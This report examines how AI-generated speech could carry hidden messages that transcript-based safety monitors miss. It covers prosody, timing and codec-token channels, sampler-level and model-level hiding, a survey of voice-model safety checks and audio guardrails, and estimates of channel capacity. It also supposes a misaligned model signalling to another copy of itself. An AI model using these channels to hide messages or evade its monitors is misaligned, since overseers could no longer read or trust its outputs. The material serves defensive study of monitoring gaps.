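# Hidden information in AI-generated speech and how to monitor for it

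## What can a spoken answer carry that its transcript leaves out?

A transcript here means the written words of a piece of speech, without its sound. A speaker can say "Your refund went through" quickly and brightly, or slowly with a pause before the last word, and the transcript is the same.

More than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), and businesses use similar models to answer phones and take bookings. Most automated safety checks on these systems are text-level monitors, which analyze only the words and would miss any information hidden in the sound. Someone who had broken into a voice service might try to smuggle out customer records through ordinary phone calls, and a model whose training had gone wrong might leave signals for another copy of itself. Whether either is practical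 depends on how much information the sound can hold, how easily it can be found or removed, and whether models have any tendency to put it there.

### Where the extra information sits

A second of speech stored as 24,000 samples of 16 bits each takes up 384,000 bits, while the two or three words spoken in that second need little more than a hundred bits as text. Most of the extra data is of no use for sending a secret message, but some of it can carry one through prosody, timing and fine spectral detail.

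Prosody is the pitch, loudness, rhythm and emphasis of speech, and a machine can get information from it. *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that takes in audio directly, on 174 clips of actors speaking the same twelve emotionally neutral sentences either happily or angrily. The model had instructions to refuse, because the setting was a workplace, and it refused to label 43.1% of the clips. Among the clips it did label, it got 84.6% of the happy ones and 48.3% of the angry ones right. These average about 66%, where guessing would give 50%, so the model got some information from the sound, though it leaned strongly towards "happy".

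In another of their tests, 43 synthetic voices said "I consider myself a great construction worker", and GPT-4o recommended promotion for 65% of the male voices and 34.8% of the female ones. The gap shrank or vanished in some variations of the test. The words were identical, so any difference in recommendations between the voices came from the audio. These experiments gave models speech as input, but a model that generates speech has to produce all the same audio features.

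A spoken answer can carry information in the pauses inside it and the delay before it starts, neither of which an ordinary transcript records. Timing is an imprecise way to carry information, because the network interferes with it. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that WebRTC, the transport technology under OpenAI's voice service, can stretch the audio slightly when data arrives late and then speed up playback to catch up. A pause that lasts 300 milliseconds when it leaves the server may therefore reach the caller with a different length. A recording made at the server would keep the original length.

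Spectral detail is how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies from moment to moment. People can't hear much of it because a loud component masks a faint one close to it in frequency, which is why an MP3 file can discard most of a recording and still sound right. A computer can exactly measure small changes in the masked regions. A listener might notice an odd pause or a strange emphasis but wouldn't hear these changes, and a speech recogniser would leave them out of the transcript.

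### How a machine produces speech

Voice assistants come in two basic designs, and the design determines which component has control over the sound.

In a cascaded system, a speech recognition model turns the caller's audio into text, a text model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model reads the reply aloud. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, and OpenAI lists its drawbacks as slow, stilted responses and information lost between the models. The separation also helps oversight in one way, because the text model never handles the audio. It could hide information only in the words, where a text-level monitor has at least a chance of detecting it, or in how long it takes to write them. The text-to-speech model produces the sound, and it typically has no access to the conversation beyond the sentence it has to read.

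A speech-to-speech model is a single model that takes in audio and produces audio directly. Uberti and Malkani say this design responds faster and preserves details that transcription loses. The same model also chooses both the words and how they sound, with access to the whole conversation.

Many speech-to-speech models are built much like text models, which work on tokens, entries from a fixed list of words and word fragments. Sound has no such list, so engineers make one with a neural codec, a learned compressor that consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder cuts sound into short frames and replaces each frame with a few numbers, called audio tokens, each of which points to an entry in a learned codebook of sound patterns. The decoder turns a sequence of audio tokens back into a waveform.

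The codec in Moshi, an openly available speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai, produces 12.5 frames a second, with eight tokens per frame. Each token selects one of 2,048 codebook entries, which takes 11 bits, so the codec produces 1,100 bits a second, down from 384,000 in the raw audio. The early tokens in each frame give a coarse approximation of the sound, and each later token encodes part of what the earlier ones missed. The last few encode texture that most listeners would struggle to describe.

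An answer then comes about in a loop:

1. The model takes in the conversation so far, including the audio tokens it has already produced.
2. It assigns a probability to every entry that could come next.
3. A piece of software called the sampler picks one entry at random, in proportion to those probabilities.
4. The model adds the chosen token to the conversation and goes back to the start, while the decoder turns finished frames into sound.

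Randomness enters at the third step. Suppose one token has a probability of 40%, another 35%, and the rest share what remains. The sampler uses a random number to pick one according to these probabilities. Developers could have the software pick the most likely token every time, but the speech then tends to sound flat or get stuck in repetition. With random draws, the same model given the same question will produce slightly different audio on each run, even where the words are the same, with differences such as a breathier vowel, a shorter gap, or a change in the texture of the consonants. This variation makes the speech sound natural, but because no single version is the correct one, the choice among them could also carry a hidden message. How much information it could carry depends on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities.

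Like speech-to-speech models, many text-to-speech components run a loop that generates audio tokens by random draws, so a sampler also affects the sound of a cascaded system. Some speech generators don't use tokens. They start from random noise and refine it into audio, so the random choice comes mostly at the beginning. Commercial developers seldom publish such details, although prices sometimes give a hint. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) lists a price of $64 per million audio output tokens for GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model released to developers in May 2026.

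### Models that listen while they speak

Until recently, nearly all of these systems took turns with the caller. A small separate model, the turn detector, predicted from the caller's silence whether the caller had finished, and the large model started running only after that. The delay before an answer therefore depended mostly on the detector and on computing time.

Full-duplex models listen and speak at the same time. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) found more than a dozen systems that claimed the label for substantially different abilities. *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (2025) reserves it for models that take in and generate speech within the same processing cycle, and classes systems that switch rapidly between listening and speaking as pseudo-full-duplex. A full-duplex system isn't always a single model. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026)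 sorts full-duplex systems into cascaded and speech-to-speech families. Moshi belongs to the speech-to-speech family. According to *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models* (2026), it conditions on the user's speech and its own at the same time, so it can interrupt or murmur agreement without anyone marking where a turn ends.

OpenAI's products show the change. Its announcement of GPT-Realtime-2 does not present that model as full-duplex. GPT-Live, which followed in July 2026, is full-duplex. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says the models listen and respond continuously, without waiting for a clearly defined turn to end. When GPT-Live-1 became available to outside developers in September, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported that it scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1 on a benchmark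 of pauses, turn-taking and interruptions. The latest version, GPT-Live-1.1, has been available to paying ChatGPT users since 15 October and to developers since 19 November, according to *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (Liberty Times). Its improvements include pronunciation and a steadier accent when the speaker switches languages.

GPT-Live sends harder questions to a separate model, such as GPT-5.5 at launch, and speaks the result. The voice model therefore handles the delivery even when another model does the reasoning.

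Full-duplex models matter for hidden information because they partly control the timing of their speech. GPT-Live chooses many times a second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call a tool. The length of a silence is therefore partly an output of the model, like its words, whereas in earlier systems it was mostly a side effect of how the system worked.

The transcript also becomes harder to make, because overlapping speech has no natural division into messages, and other parts of ChatGPT, including some of its safety infrastructure, still rely on messages. Uberti and Malkani describe a server that uses partial transcripts and timing signals to infer whose turn it is, and revises the newest message until the attribution is reliable. If the assistant says "mm hmm" while the user is talking, that sound may not get its own message. So a transcript of a full-duplex conversation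 may lack some of the assistant's utterances as well as their tone.

### Prisoners, wardens and watermarks

The standard way to think about hidden messages is "the prisoners' problem", which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons set out in 1983. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters on condition that he can read every one, and he stops delivering the mail if a letter is in code or looks suspicious. The prisoners therefore have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

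The prisoners need steganography, which hides a message inside something ordinary so that its existence goes unnoticed. Encryption does not help them, since an encrypted letter is obviously secret. The warden can respond with steganalysis, which means testing material statistically for hidden messages. More crudely, he can have every letter retyped before he delivers it, which destroys anything hidden in the handwriting, whether or not he suspected it was there.

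A voice system, or someone who has tampered with it, could hide a message in the sound of its speech for a person or machine that records the call and knows what to look for. The company that runs the system, or an outside auditor, can monitor for such messages, but at present these monitors mostly read transcripts and let the audio through unchanged.

A covert channel is any route for information that a system's overseers did not intend or do not watch. The computer scientist Butler Lampson introduced the term in 1973 while working out how to stop a program from leaking its users' data. In one of his examples, a program signals to another by changing how heavily it loads the machine they share. Steganography uses such a channel deliberately, but a covert channel can also arise by accident. If a voice agent always hesitated a little longer when a customer's account carried a fraud warning,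 an attentive caller could learn about the warning, even if nobody had designed the agent to reveal it.

A watermark is an authorised hidden signal that marks where audio came from. Since 31 July 2026, supported audio from GPT-Live has carried SynthID, a watermark developed at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI offers a public tool that checks files for it. Watermarking is technically similar to steganography, because both put a signal into sound that listeners should not notice and that a machine can recover. It differs in that the provider announces that the watermark exists. The content is typically small, in essence "this system made this", and the need to survive copying and editing limits how much a watermark can hold. Millions of people already listen to AI speech with a machine-readable signal in it. However, a watermark detector detects only its own mark, so it gives an overseer little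 help against other signals.

### Tone that listeners are meant to hear

Listeners can hear much of what a transcript omits. OpenAI advertises that GPT-Realtime-2 can speak calmly while it resolves a problem or sound upbeat when it confirms that something worked, and developers who use GPT-Live-1 can set its tone and pace in their written instructions. A caller who hears an apologetic voice understands that the company is sorry, or wants to seem sorry, but a monitor that reads only the text misses this.

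Audibility is a poor test for telling hidden information from ordinary expression. Suppose an agent used an apologetic tone as a prearranged sign that the caller's balance exceeded some threshold. Everyone on the line could hear the tone, but the information would still be hidden because only the accomplice would know what the tone meant. This makes hidden signals in prosody hard to detect, because a monitor that flagged every unusual emphasis would mostly flag ordinary expressive speech.

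Some cases are hard to classify. A voice that turns warmer whenever it mentions an expensive product influences the listener in a way that the transcript doesn't record and the company may not admit to. Monitoring only the text would miss this. But it is closer to salesmanship than to steganography, because the warmth affects the listener and doesn't pass a message to anyone else.

### The sampler or the model

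Hidden information can enter generated speech through the sampler or the model, and a defence that works against one route may not work against the other.

Anyone who controls the random draws can do sampler-level hiding: an intruder on the provider's servers, a dishonest employee, or someone running an openly available model on their own computer. The model and its probabilities stay the same, but the draws depend on a secret message instead of chance. If this person arranges the draws well, the output follows the same probabilities as ordinary output, so a listener who has only the audio has no statistical irregularity to find. Researchers call this distribution-preserving hiding. A provider that controls the software can check for it by fixing the source of random numbers in advance, keeping a log, and later re-running a sample of conversations on a trusted machine. If the new audio tokens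 differ from the originals by more than small numerical errors can explain, someone has interfered with the draws.

In model-level hiding, the model's own probabilities shift with the secret, so no one has to tamper with the sampler. For instance, a model might make a certain kind of pause slightly more likely whenever the caller's file contains a particular fact. An attacker could plant this behavior through the training data, or it could in principle develop during training without anyone intending it. The replay check can't detect it, because a trusted machine running the same model with the same random numbers reproduces the suspect audio token for token. An overseer has to change the secret, hold the rest of the conversation fixed, and see whether the probabilities change. That requires access to the inside of the model and a reasonable guess about what the secret might be.

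The model is also limited, because it can change the probability of each token but can't choose which one is sampled. This randomness adds noise to any hidden message. The model can shift the probabilities a lot, which makes the message clearer but the shift easier to measure, or shift them slightly and spread the message over a large number of tokens.

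## What do safety checks on voice models examine?

Developers usually publish a system card or model card when they release a voice model. The card describes how they tested the model and which safeguards run while people use it. These cards are the main public evidence about whether anyone checks the audio itself.

### GPT-4o: transcripts and a check on the voice

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (August 2024) describes checks on the speech-to-speech model behind ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. Software transcribed both the user's speech and the model's reply, then ran OpenAI's existing moderation classifier on the text. It blocked the reply when the text fell into certain high-severity categories. For erotic and violent speech, the classifier checked the transcript of the user's request.

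Testing before release also relied on text. OpenAI took written test questions, had a text-to-speech system read them to GPT-4o, and scored only the words of the reply, except in tests of the voice itself, such as those for voice cloning. GPT-4o avoided unsafe content in 95% of written replies and 93% of spoken ones, and OpenAI concluded that its safety training had carried over from text to speech. However, the 93% measures only the words of the spoken replies, so it would have been the same however loudly the model spoke.

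One check did analyze the sound. OpenAI allowed GPT-4o to speak only in preset voices, which it had created with actors. A separate classifier compared the output with the chosen voice while the audio was streaming and blocked the output if the voices didn't match. In OpenAI's internal test on English conversations, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation from the chosen voice (a recall of 1.0), and about 4% of its alarms were false (a precision of 0.96). In other languages the precision was 0.95.

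One reason OpenAI built this classifier is that, in rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally imitated the user's voice. The audio carried characteristics of the user's speech even though nobody was trying to hide a message. Text moderation can't detect this kind of information, because a transcript of the reply would have looked normal.

OpenAI acknowledged in the card that generated audio may have properties that the text doesn't capture, such as background noise, sound effects or an unexpected voice. It therefore supplemented the scoring of transcripts with classifiers for particular kinds of unwanted audio. It also built filters to block music, as part of its copyright protections. This approach works for problems that someone has thought of in advance.

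The company also measured how the voice affects listeners. In a study with more than 3,800 participants, AI audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as human recordings did, and spoken conversations with the AI had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. This kind of experiment can detect the influence of tone, because participants respond to everything they hear, but it would not detect a signal meant for a machine or an accomplice.

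More than 100 outside red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave, tested GPT-4o before release, and OpenAI says at least one reported expertise in steganography. However, there is no sign that anyone tested the model's speech for hidden information. The system card's chapters on observed safety problems, dangerous capabilities and outside assessments contain no findings about steganography. The list of risks that the red teamers covered, which runs from violent content to privacy and copyright, doesn't include hidden messages. A steganography expert may have been working on images instead, which GPT-4o can also take in and produce.

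### GPT-Live: checks during the conversation

OpenAI launched its full-duplex GPT-Live models in July 2026. Its card for these models describes a system that checks inputs and generated outputs during the conversation. If the system detects potentially unsafe content, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources in text, or end the conversation.

OpenAI does not specify whether these checks analyze a running transcript, the waveform, the audio tokens or some combination. Some evidence suggests they use transcripts. OpenAI designed the safeguards to be on par with those for its text models, and GPT-Live uses the same infrastructure for monitoring, review and enforcement. Uberti and Malkani also describe a server that turns the conversation into messages, partly to support safety infrastructure. But OpenAI refers to new safeguards specifically for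 voice, and some of these could analyze the sound. The card doesn't mention the approved-voice classifier from 2024, so it is unclear whether OpenAI runs it on GPT-Live.

According to the card, OpenAI used recordings from users who had chosen to share them for one set of tests. It transcribed these spoken prompts, generated the model's responses and evaluated the responses for safety, but it doesn't specify whether it evaluated them as audio or as text. For another set, it wrote difficult prompts based on its safety policies and converted them to speech.

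GPT-Live-1 scored 0.97 for illicit behavior on both sets, while the previous voice model scored 0.74 and 0.63. On the recordings from users, the score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which OpenAI says is not statistically significant. OpenAI chose cases that were hard for its older models, so these scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. The sound of the voice could matter a lot for emotional reliance, since a warm voice might encourage an attachment that the same words in a flat voice would not.

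Red teamers tested GPT-Live with the system-level safeguards switched off. Some of their topics involved sound: child-like voices, impersonation, speaker identification and distorted audio. The card does not cover steganography or covert channels, and it includes no test that compares the audio of replies that have the same wording.

### Amazon, Google and xAI

Of the other large developers, Amazon describes the widest range of tests on the sound itself. In a technical report on its speech-to-speech model Nova Sonic, which it published in April 2025 and updated that June, Amazon lists checks that:

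- prosody and tone remain appropriate, as well as the content
- the generated voice stays faithful to its predefined profile
- the model produces only speech, with no music or sound effects
- the watermark in the audio survives various transformations

Amazon's red teamers also looked for manipulative uses of vocal tone. The company gives no scores for these tests. It moderates inputs and outputs while the model is in use, but does not disclose whether it moderates text or sound.

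The tests of tone are the most relevant to hidden signals in prosody, but they have a different purpose. They could catch a voice that sounds cheerful about a bereavement, but probably not one that switches between two acceptable tones depending on a fact in the caller's file, because each reply would pass on its own.

Amazon released a successor, Nova 2 Sonic, in December 2025. Amazon's *Nova 2 Technical Report* describes how the company adapted its automated red-teaming system to Sonic's new features, but the section on responsible AI gives no safety results specific to speech. Amazon focused its tests for severe risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, on other models in the family. The *Nova 2 Sonic* documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, links to a separate service card for the model.

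AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2* report that an update in May 2026 reduced speaker drift, where the voice changes without reason, by 52% on an internal data set of customer service calls. The update also cut "speech generation hallucinations" by 88%, which made the model more accurate when it spoke codes, prices, addresses and phone numbers. This suggests that the earlier version sometimes said the wrong number. A monitor that read the intended text instead of a fresh transcription of the audio would miss errors like these.

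Google's cards give less information about sound. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) describes a voice model for live conversation. Google used automated tests, human evaluators and red teaming to check the model against policies on child sexual abuse, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, sexually explicit content and medical advice. The card describes no check on the waveform and refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for risks and mitigations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) follows the same pattern, but notes that the translation model's voices can be inconsistent and may shift after a long pause. A monitor that flagged every unexplained change of voice would therefore raise many false alarms. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a newer voice model card, for Gemini 3.8 Audio, dated 24 September 2026.

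For the most severe risks, Google relied on an evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a more capable model that had stayed below Google's danger thresholds, instead of testing Gemini 3.1 Flash Live separately. This shortcut is reasonable for checking whether a model knows how to make a weapon, but not for checking whether speech contains hidden information, because a test of a stronger model provides no evidence about a voice model's audio unless the test included generated audio.

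xAI, the developer of Grok, offers a voice agent to outside developers. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) explains that the company monitors the public's interactions with Grok on the social network X and responds to risks as they appear. Public scrutiny of this kind doesn't reach a private phone call between a customer and a company's voice agent. xAI's developer documentation shows how to connect to the agent and choose its voice, but a search for a safety card specific to the agent found none.

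OpenAI's GPT-Live card, Amazon's Nova Sonic report and Google's two cards describe no test of generated speech for hidden messages. The companies may run such tests privately and would have some reason to keep the details from people who want to evade the tests, but outsiders can't assume the tests exist.

### A guardrail that analyzes the waveform

Academic researchers have built checks that make more use of the sound. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) present a guardrail, which is software that runs alongside a model and allows or blocks its inputs and outputs. They first defined a set of audio risks based on the safety policies of more than 20 platforms, including Spotify, Zoom and Discord. Then they built a benchmark with 13,535 clips in English and further clips in 16 other languages. It includes public figures' cloned voices, children's voices, and noises such as gunfire and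 screams. They kept an unsafe clip only if ordinary moderation of its transcript had failed to flag it.

AudioGuard processes a clip as follows:

1. A component named SoundGuard analyzes the waveform and gives a score from 0 to 1 to each label on a fixed list. The list contains more than 6,000 public figures, a label for a child's voice, and several kinds of harmful sound.
2. In parallel, a second component transcribes the speech, and a small language model labels the transcript either as safe or as one of fifteen types of risk, such as fraud or misinformation.
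3. A set of rules combines the results. A rule applies only if every score it refers to reaches a threshold. For example, one rule might block a clip when the scores for a public figure's voice and for misinformation are both at least 0.5.

Accuracy depends heavily on the thresholds. Averaged over the three parts of the benchmark, it was 0.866 with all thresholds at 0.5, but only 0.358 at 0.1 and 0.404 at 0.9.

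SoundGuard identified the voice in the speech clips with an accuracy of 0.832. Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio, two general models given the audio and instructed to act as a safety judge, scored 0.357 and 0.289. The gap was much smaller when the task was only to classify the content as safe or unsafe. AudioGuard's text component scored 0.936 on that task, Gemini 3 scored 0.934 and GPT-Audio scored 0.846. The general models were therefore much more accurate at classifying what was said than at recognising who was speaking.

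The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in how well the systems analyze sound. The general models had to write the celebrity's name in exactly the expected form, whereas SoundGuard chose from a list it had trained on. OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and if GPT-Audio had similar training, its low score would partly reflect refusals. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. On clips from tests of the voice service ElevenLabs, AudioGuard scores 0.890 for getting both the sound and the content right but only 0.790 for the sound alone, which is impossible if both figures cover the same clips. The large gap on speech is still good evidence that a specialized detector can find things in the waveform that a general model misses.

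### When audio helps a safety judge

Another option is to give a general model the audio and transcript and ask it how safe the conversation is. Ivry and Watanabe (2026), in *LALM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well this works. They started with 100 harmless synthetic dialogues of three to ten turns. GPT-4o made each unsafe version by rewriting a single turn to fit one of eight unsafe categories and one of five severity levels, and a text-to-speech system spoke the new turn in the original speaker's voice. This produced 24,000 unsafe dialogues. As a check, five people rated a sample of 160 dialogues, recognising 97% of the unsafe ones and wrongly marking 15% of the harmless ones as unsafe.

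Six audio-language models then rated the dialogues from 0 for unsafe to 1 for safe, using the transcript, the audio or both. LLaMA, a text-only model, provided a comparison. Ivry and Watanabe measured two main properties:

- **Sensitivity** is how far a judge's average score drops from the harmless dialogues to the unsafe ones, at the severity level where the drop is smallest.
- **Specificity** is the share of the ten possible pairs of severity levels that the judge puts in the right order.

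The effect of audio depended on the model. Audio Flamingo 3 had a sensitivity of 0.154 from audio alone and 0.28 from the transcript, and adding audio to the transcript did not help. MERaLiON was most sensitive with audio alone, at 0.23. For Qwen2-Audio, adding audio to the transcript barely changed sensitivity but raised specificity from 0.667 to 0.800. Gemini 2.5 Flash performed about the same with every combination of inputs. Across the judges, audio was most useful for hate and deception, raising specificity from about 0.54 to 0.71 for hate and from 0.61 to 0.76 for deception.

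The text-only LLaMA with perfect transcripts had the highest sensitivity, 0.457. Its sensitivity fell to 0.282 when it received transcripts from the larger of two versions of Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, even though that version got only about 2% of the words in the unsafe turns wrong. According to Ivry and Watanabe, the evidence of harm is often in a few words, so a few errors can erase it. A text-level monitor may therefore miss some harmful speech even when all of the harm is in the words.

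Ivry and Watanabe reversed the audio in 160-millisecond segments to test whether the judges used prosody. This makes the words unintelligible but keeps the length and the rise and fall of loudness. Some effects of the audio persisted, so certain judges do respond to how people speak. But the direction of the effect varied, and it didn't always improve the ratings.

In this benchmark, GPT-4o put the harm into the words. The results therefore show how much sound helps a judge looking for harmful wording, but they provide little evidence about a signal that exists only in the sound.

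### Why these detectors would miss hidden messages

Checks on the waveform also give a little protection against hidden messages. The approved-voice classifier should stop a model from signalling by switching to another speaker's voice, and a music filter might stop it from signalling with a tune. Most hidden messages would still get past these checks.

A classifier gives scores only for the labels it has. SoundGuard has thousands of labels for voices and a few for harmful noises, but none for hidden messages. If an ordinary adult voice carried a hidden message in its fine spectral detail, the correct output from SoundGuard would be low scores for every label.

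Adding a label for hidden messages would be hard because developers would need examples to train on. Kang and colleagues had three people review their clips and kept only those on which all three agreed. Reviewers can label a scream or a child's voice this way, but not a message they can't hear. Developers would have to create the examples using known hiding methods, with matched versions of each clip with and without a message, as researchers do to train detectors in steganalysis. A detector trained this way may miss messages hidden by methods that weren't in its training data.

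These systems also discard much of the detail that could carry a hidden message. SoundGuard uses a network that other researchers trained to tell speakers apart. Such a network learns to produce similar results for different recordings of the same person, so it learns to ignore most of the differences between them. General audio models lose detail too. MERaLiON compresses its audio input by a factor of 15 before the language model processes it, and Ivry and Watanabe suggest that this can blur fine cues in the words and prosody.

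A signal in prosody might survive this processing, but it would be hard to recognise from one call. If the signal were a prearranged apologetic tone, for instance, each apology would sound normal, and the pattern would appear only when someone compared many calls with the account data. AudioGuard rates each clip separately, and the judges rate each dialogue separately, so neither could find the pattern.

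The table lists the checks from these documents and studies. The last column gives examples of what each would probably miss.

| Check | What it examines | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation of GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | Transcripts of the user's speech and the model's reply | Signals in tone, timing or fine detail, and harmful words that the recogniser gets wrong |
| Approved-voice classifier (OpenAI, 2024) | Whether the output matches the chosen preset voice | Any signal in the approved voice |
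| Live checks on GPT-Live (OpenAI, 2026) | Inputs and outputs during the conversation, in a form OpenAI does not specify | All signals in the sound, if the checks use only transcripts |
| Tests of delivery (Amazon, 2025) | Tone, voice drift, music and sound effects | A choice between two acceptable tones, and inaudible signals |
| Watermark audits (Amazon, 2025) | Whether Amazon's own watermark survives changes to the audio | Every other hidden signal |
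| Content evaluations (Google DeepMind, 2026) | Compliance with policies on harmful content | Signals in a reply with harmless content |
| Monitoring of Grok on X (xAI, 2025) | The public's interactions with Grok | Signals in private voice calls |
| SoundGuard (Kang and colleagues) | The waveform, for known voices and harmful noises | A message in an ordinary voice |
| Audio-language judges (Ivry and Watanabe) | A transcript, compressed audio or both, for unsafe content | Detail lost in compression, and patterns across several calls |

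## How much could be hidden in the fine detail of generated speech?

None of the published safety checks would detect a message in the fine detail of an ordinary voice, so the possible harm depends partly on how long such a message can be. The capacity of a channel is the maximum rate at which it can carry hidden information, measured here in bits per second of audio unless stated otherwise. A channel with a capacity of one bit per minute could reveal that a customer's account has a fraud warning, but it would need almost an hour to send a card number.

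The size of a generated audio file overstates how much hidden information it can hold. A second of uncompressed speech takes up 384,000 bits, but in a model like Moshi the decoder computes all of them deterministically from 100 audio tokens. Unless someone edits the sound afterwards, the waveform can't hold more hidden information than the tokens do. How much the tokens can hold depends on their entropy, a measure of how unpredictable they are.

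### Entropy

Entropy is the average number of bits needed to specify the outcome of an uncertain choice. A fair coin flip has one bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely options has two. A coin that lands heads 99% of the time has only 0.08 bits, because the result is rarely a surprise. A choice with only one possible outcome has zero entropy.

Entropy is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all the options, where p is each option's probability. If a speech model gives one token a probability of 40%, another 35%, and five others 5% each, the first two contribute about 0.53 bits each and the other five contribute 1.08 bits together, for a total of 2.14 bits. This choice is about as unpredictable as one among four or five equally likely tokens.

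A hidden message needs freedom in the choice of tokens, so a token the model is certain of can't carry any of it. If four tokens are equally likely, the choice among them can encode two bits. If the message is encrypted, its bits look like coin flips, so the choice still looks random to anyone without the key.

### The upper limit

Call the hidden message M, the audio A, and the transcript T, and let T also include the rest of the conversation. The information that the audio gives about the message, to someone who already knows T, is

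I(M; A | T) = H(A | T) − H(A | T, M)

H(A|T) is the entropy of the audio once the words and context are known. H(A|T,M) is the entropy that remains for someone who also knows the message. The hidden information is H(A|T) minus H(A|T,M), so it can't exceed H(A|T), because the entropy of digital audio can't be negative. A secret key that the accomplices agreed on beforehand doesn't raise this limit, because extra knowledge never increases entropy on average.

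The limit is most useful for distribution-preserving hiding, because the entropy is then the same as in ordinary speech, which a developer can measure without knowing the hiding method. The limit therefore covers methods that nobody has invented yet. Someone willing to distort the probabilities can exceed the limit, but this leaves statistical evidence and may make the speech sound worse.

H(A|T) is easiest to measure for a text-to-speech model, which has the whole sentence before it starts generating audio. The developer can calculate the entropy of each token from the model's probabilities and add up the results. In a model that produces words and sound together, this sum would be somewhat higher than H(A|T), because part of the uncertainty at each step is about which words come next.

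Researchers call a distribution-preserving method perfectly secure when its output has exactly the same distribution as ordinary output. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026), de Witt and colleagues showed in 2023 that a method is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling, which is a joint probability distribution for the message and the output that leaves each with its original distribution. Wang, Pei and colleagues explain in *SparSamp* (2025) that the most efficient secure method comes from the coupling with the lowest joint entropy.

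In text, practical methods come close to the limit. With the full vocabulary available, the SparSamp method hid an average of 5.98 bits per token in text from GPT-2, an older language model, out of about 6.00 bits of entropy. When Wang and colleagues restricted the sampler to the most likely tokens, which together made up 80% of the probability, the entropy fell to 3.69 bits and the hidden rate to 3.60. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) reports using almost 100% of the entropy, and *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (2026) proves that its method's rate approaches the average entropy per token as messages get longer. The limit is therefore a realistic estimate of what a skilled attacker who controls the sampler could achieve, provided the receiver gets every token intact.

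Model-level hiding falls much further below the limit because the random draws keep the audio unpredictable even to someone who knows the message, which makes H(A|T,M) large. Suppose a model can turn a 50–50 choice into a 60–40 choice, with one secret bit determining which option becomes more likely. Each draw gives the receiver 0.03 bits of information, so 100 draws a second would carry about 3 bits per second. A 90–10 shift would raise the rate to 53 bits per second but would be much easier to detect.

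### An example with Moshi's codec

*Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (Lee, Jeong and Liu, 2026) tests a watermark on Moshi. The paper's description of Moshi's codec, Mimi, matches the rate of 1,100 bits per second (12.5 frames per second, each with eight 11-bit tokens), which is the upper limit on capacity for hidden information.

Reaching this ceiling would require every value to be equally likely at every step. The output wouldn't be speech, because a model has to favor some sounds over others to speak a particular sentence.

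If each token instead had 2 bits of real freedom once the transcript and all earlier tokens are known, the capacity would be 200 bits per second, or 1,500 bytes per minute. The 2 bits are an assumption, since none of the research described here gives a measured value in bits for Moshi or a similar model. Each additional tenth of a bit per token would add 10 bits per second.

At 200 bits per second, sending a 16-digit card number takes about a quarter of a second. A minute of speech could hold about 250 words of hidden plain text, more than the 150 or so words a person speaks in that time. But sending 100 gigabytes over a single call would take about 127 years. Using 10,000 simultaneous calls would reduce this to less than five days, if the accomplices could record them all.

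The ceiling varies widely between codecs. *Speak, Read and Prompt* (2023) describes a text-to-speech system whose codec produces 150 acoustic tokens per second, each with 1,024 possible values, so its ceiling is 1,500 bits per second. Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, examined codecs with rates from 650 to 24,000 bits per second, including Mimi at 4,400, four times the rate Moshi uses.

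### How free is each token?

Park and colleagues measured the entropy of the first token in each Mimi frame, using clean recordings of human speech. It was 10.2 bits out of a possible 11, which suggests that the true capacity may be close to the maximum.

But this measurement is based only on how often each token occurs overall, and doesn't account for the earlier tokens or the words being spoken. In English, for example, a letter has about four bits of entropy based on frequency alone, but Claude Shannon estimated about one bit for a reader who can see the preceding text. Park and colleagues also merged immediate repeats of a token before counting, which removes some of the predictability. The 10.2 bits is therefore an upper limit on how freely each token can vary, and is probably far above the true value.

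Audio tokens are partly predictable from the ones before them. *Analysing the Language of Neural Audio Codecs* (Park, Takamichi and colleagues, 2025) examined six other codecs and found that sequences of two or three tokens repeat often enough to be more compressible than sequences of two or three words. *LMCodec* (2023) uses this predictability to compress tokens losslessly, with a model that predicts each token from the earlier ones.

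*End-to-End Training for Discrete Token LLM based TTS System* (2026) argues that a good speech tokenizer should have high entropy per token and strong dependence between successive tokens. High entropy raises the maximum amount of information that could be hidden in the tokens, but strong dependence reduces how much of that capacity is usable.

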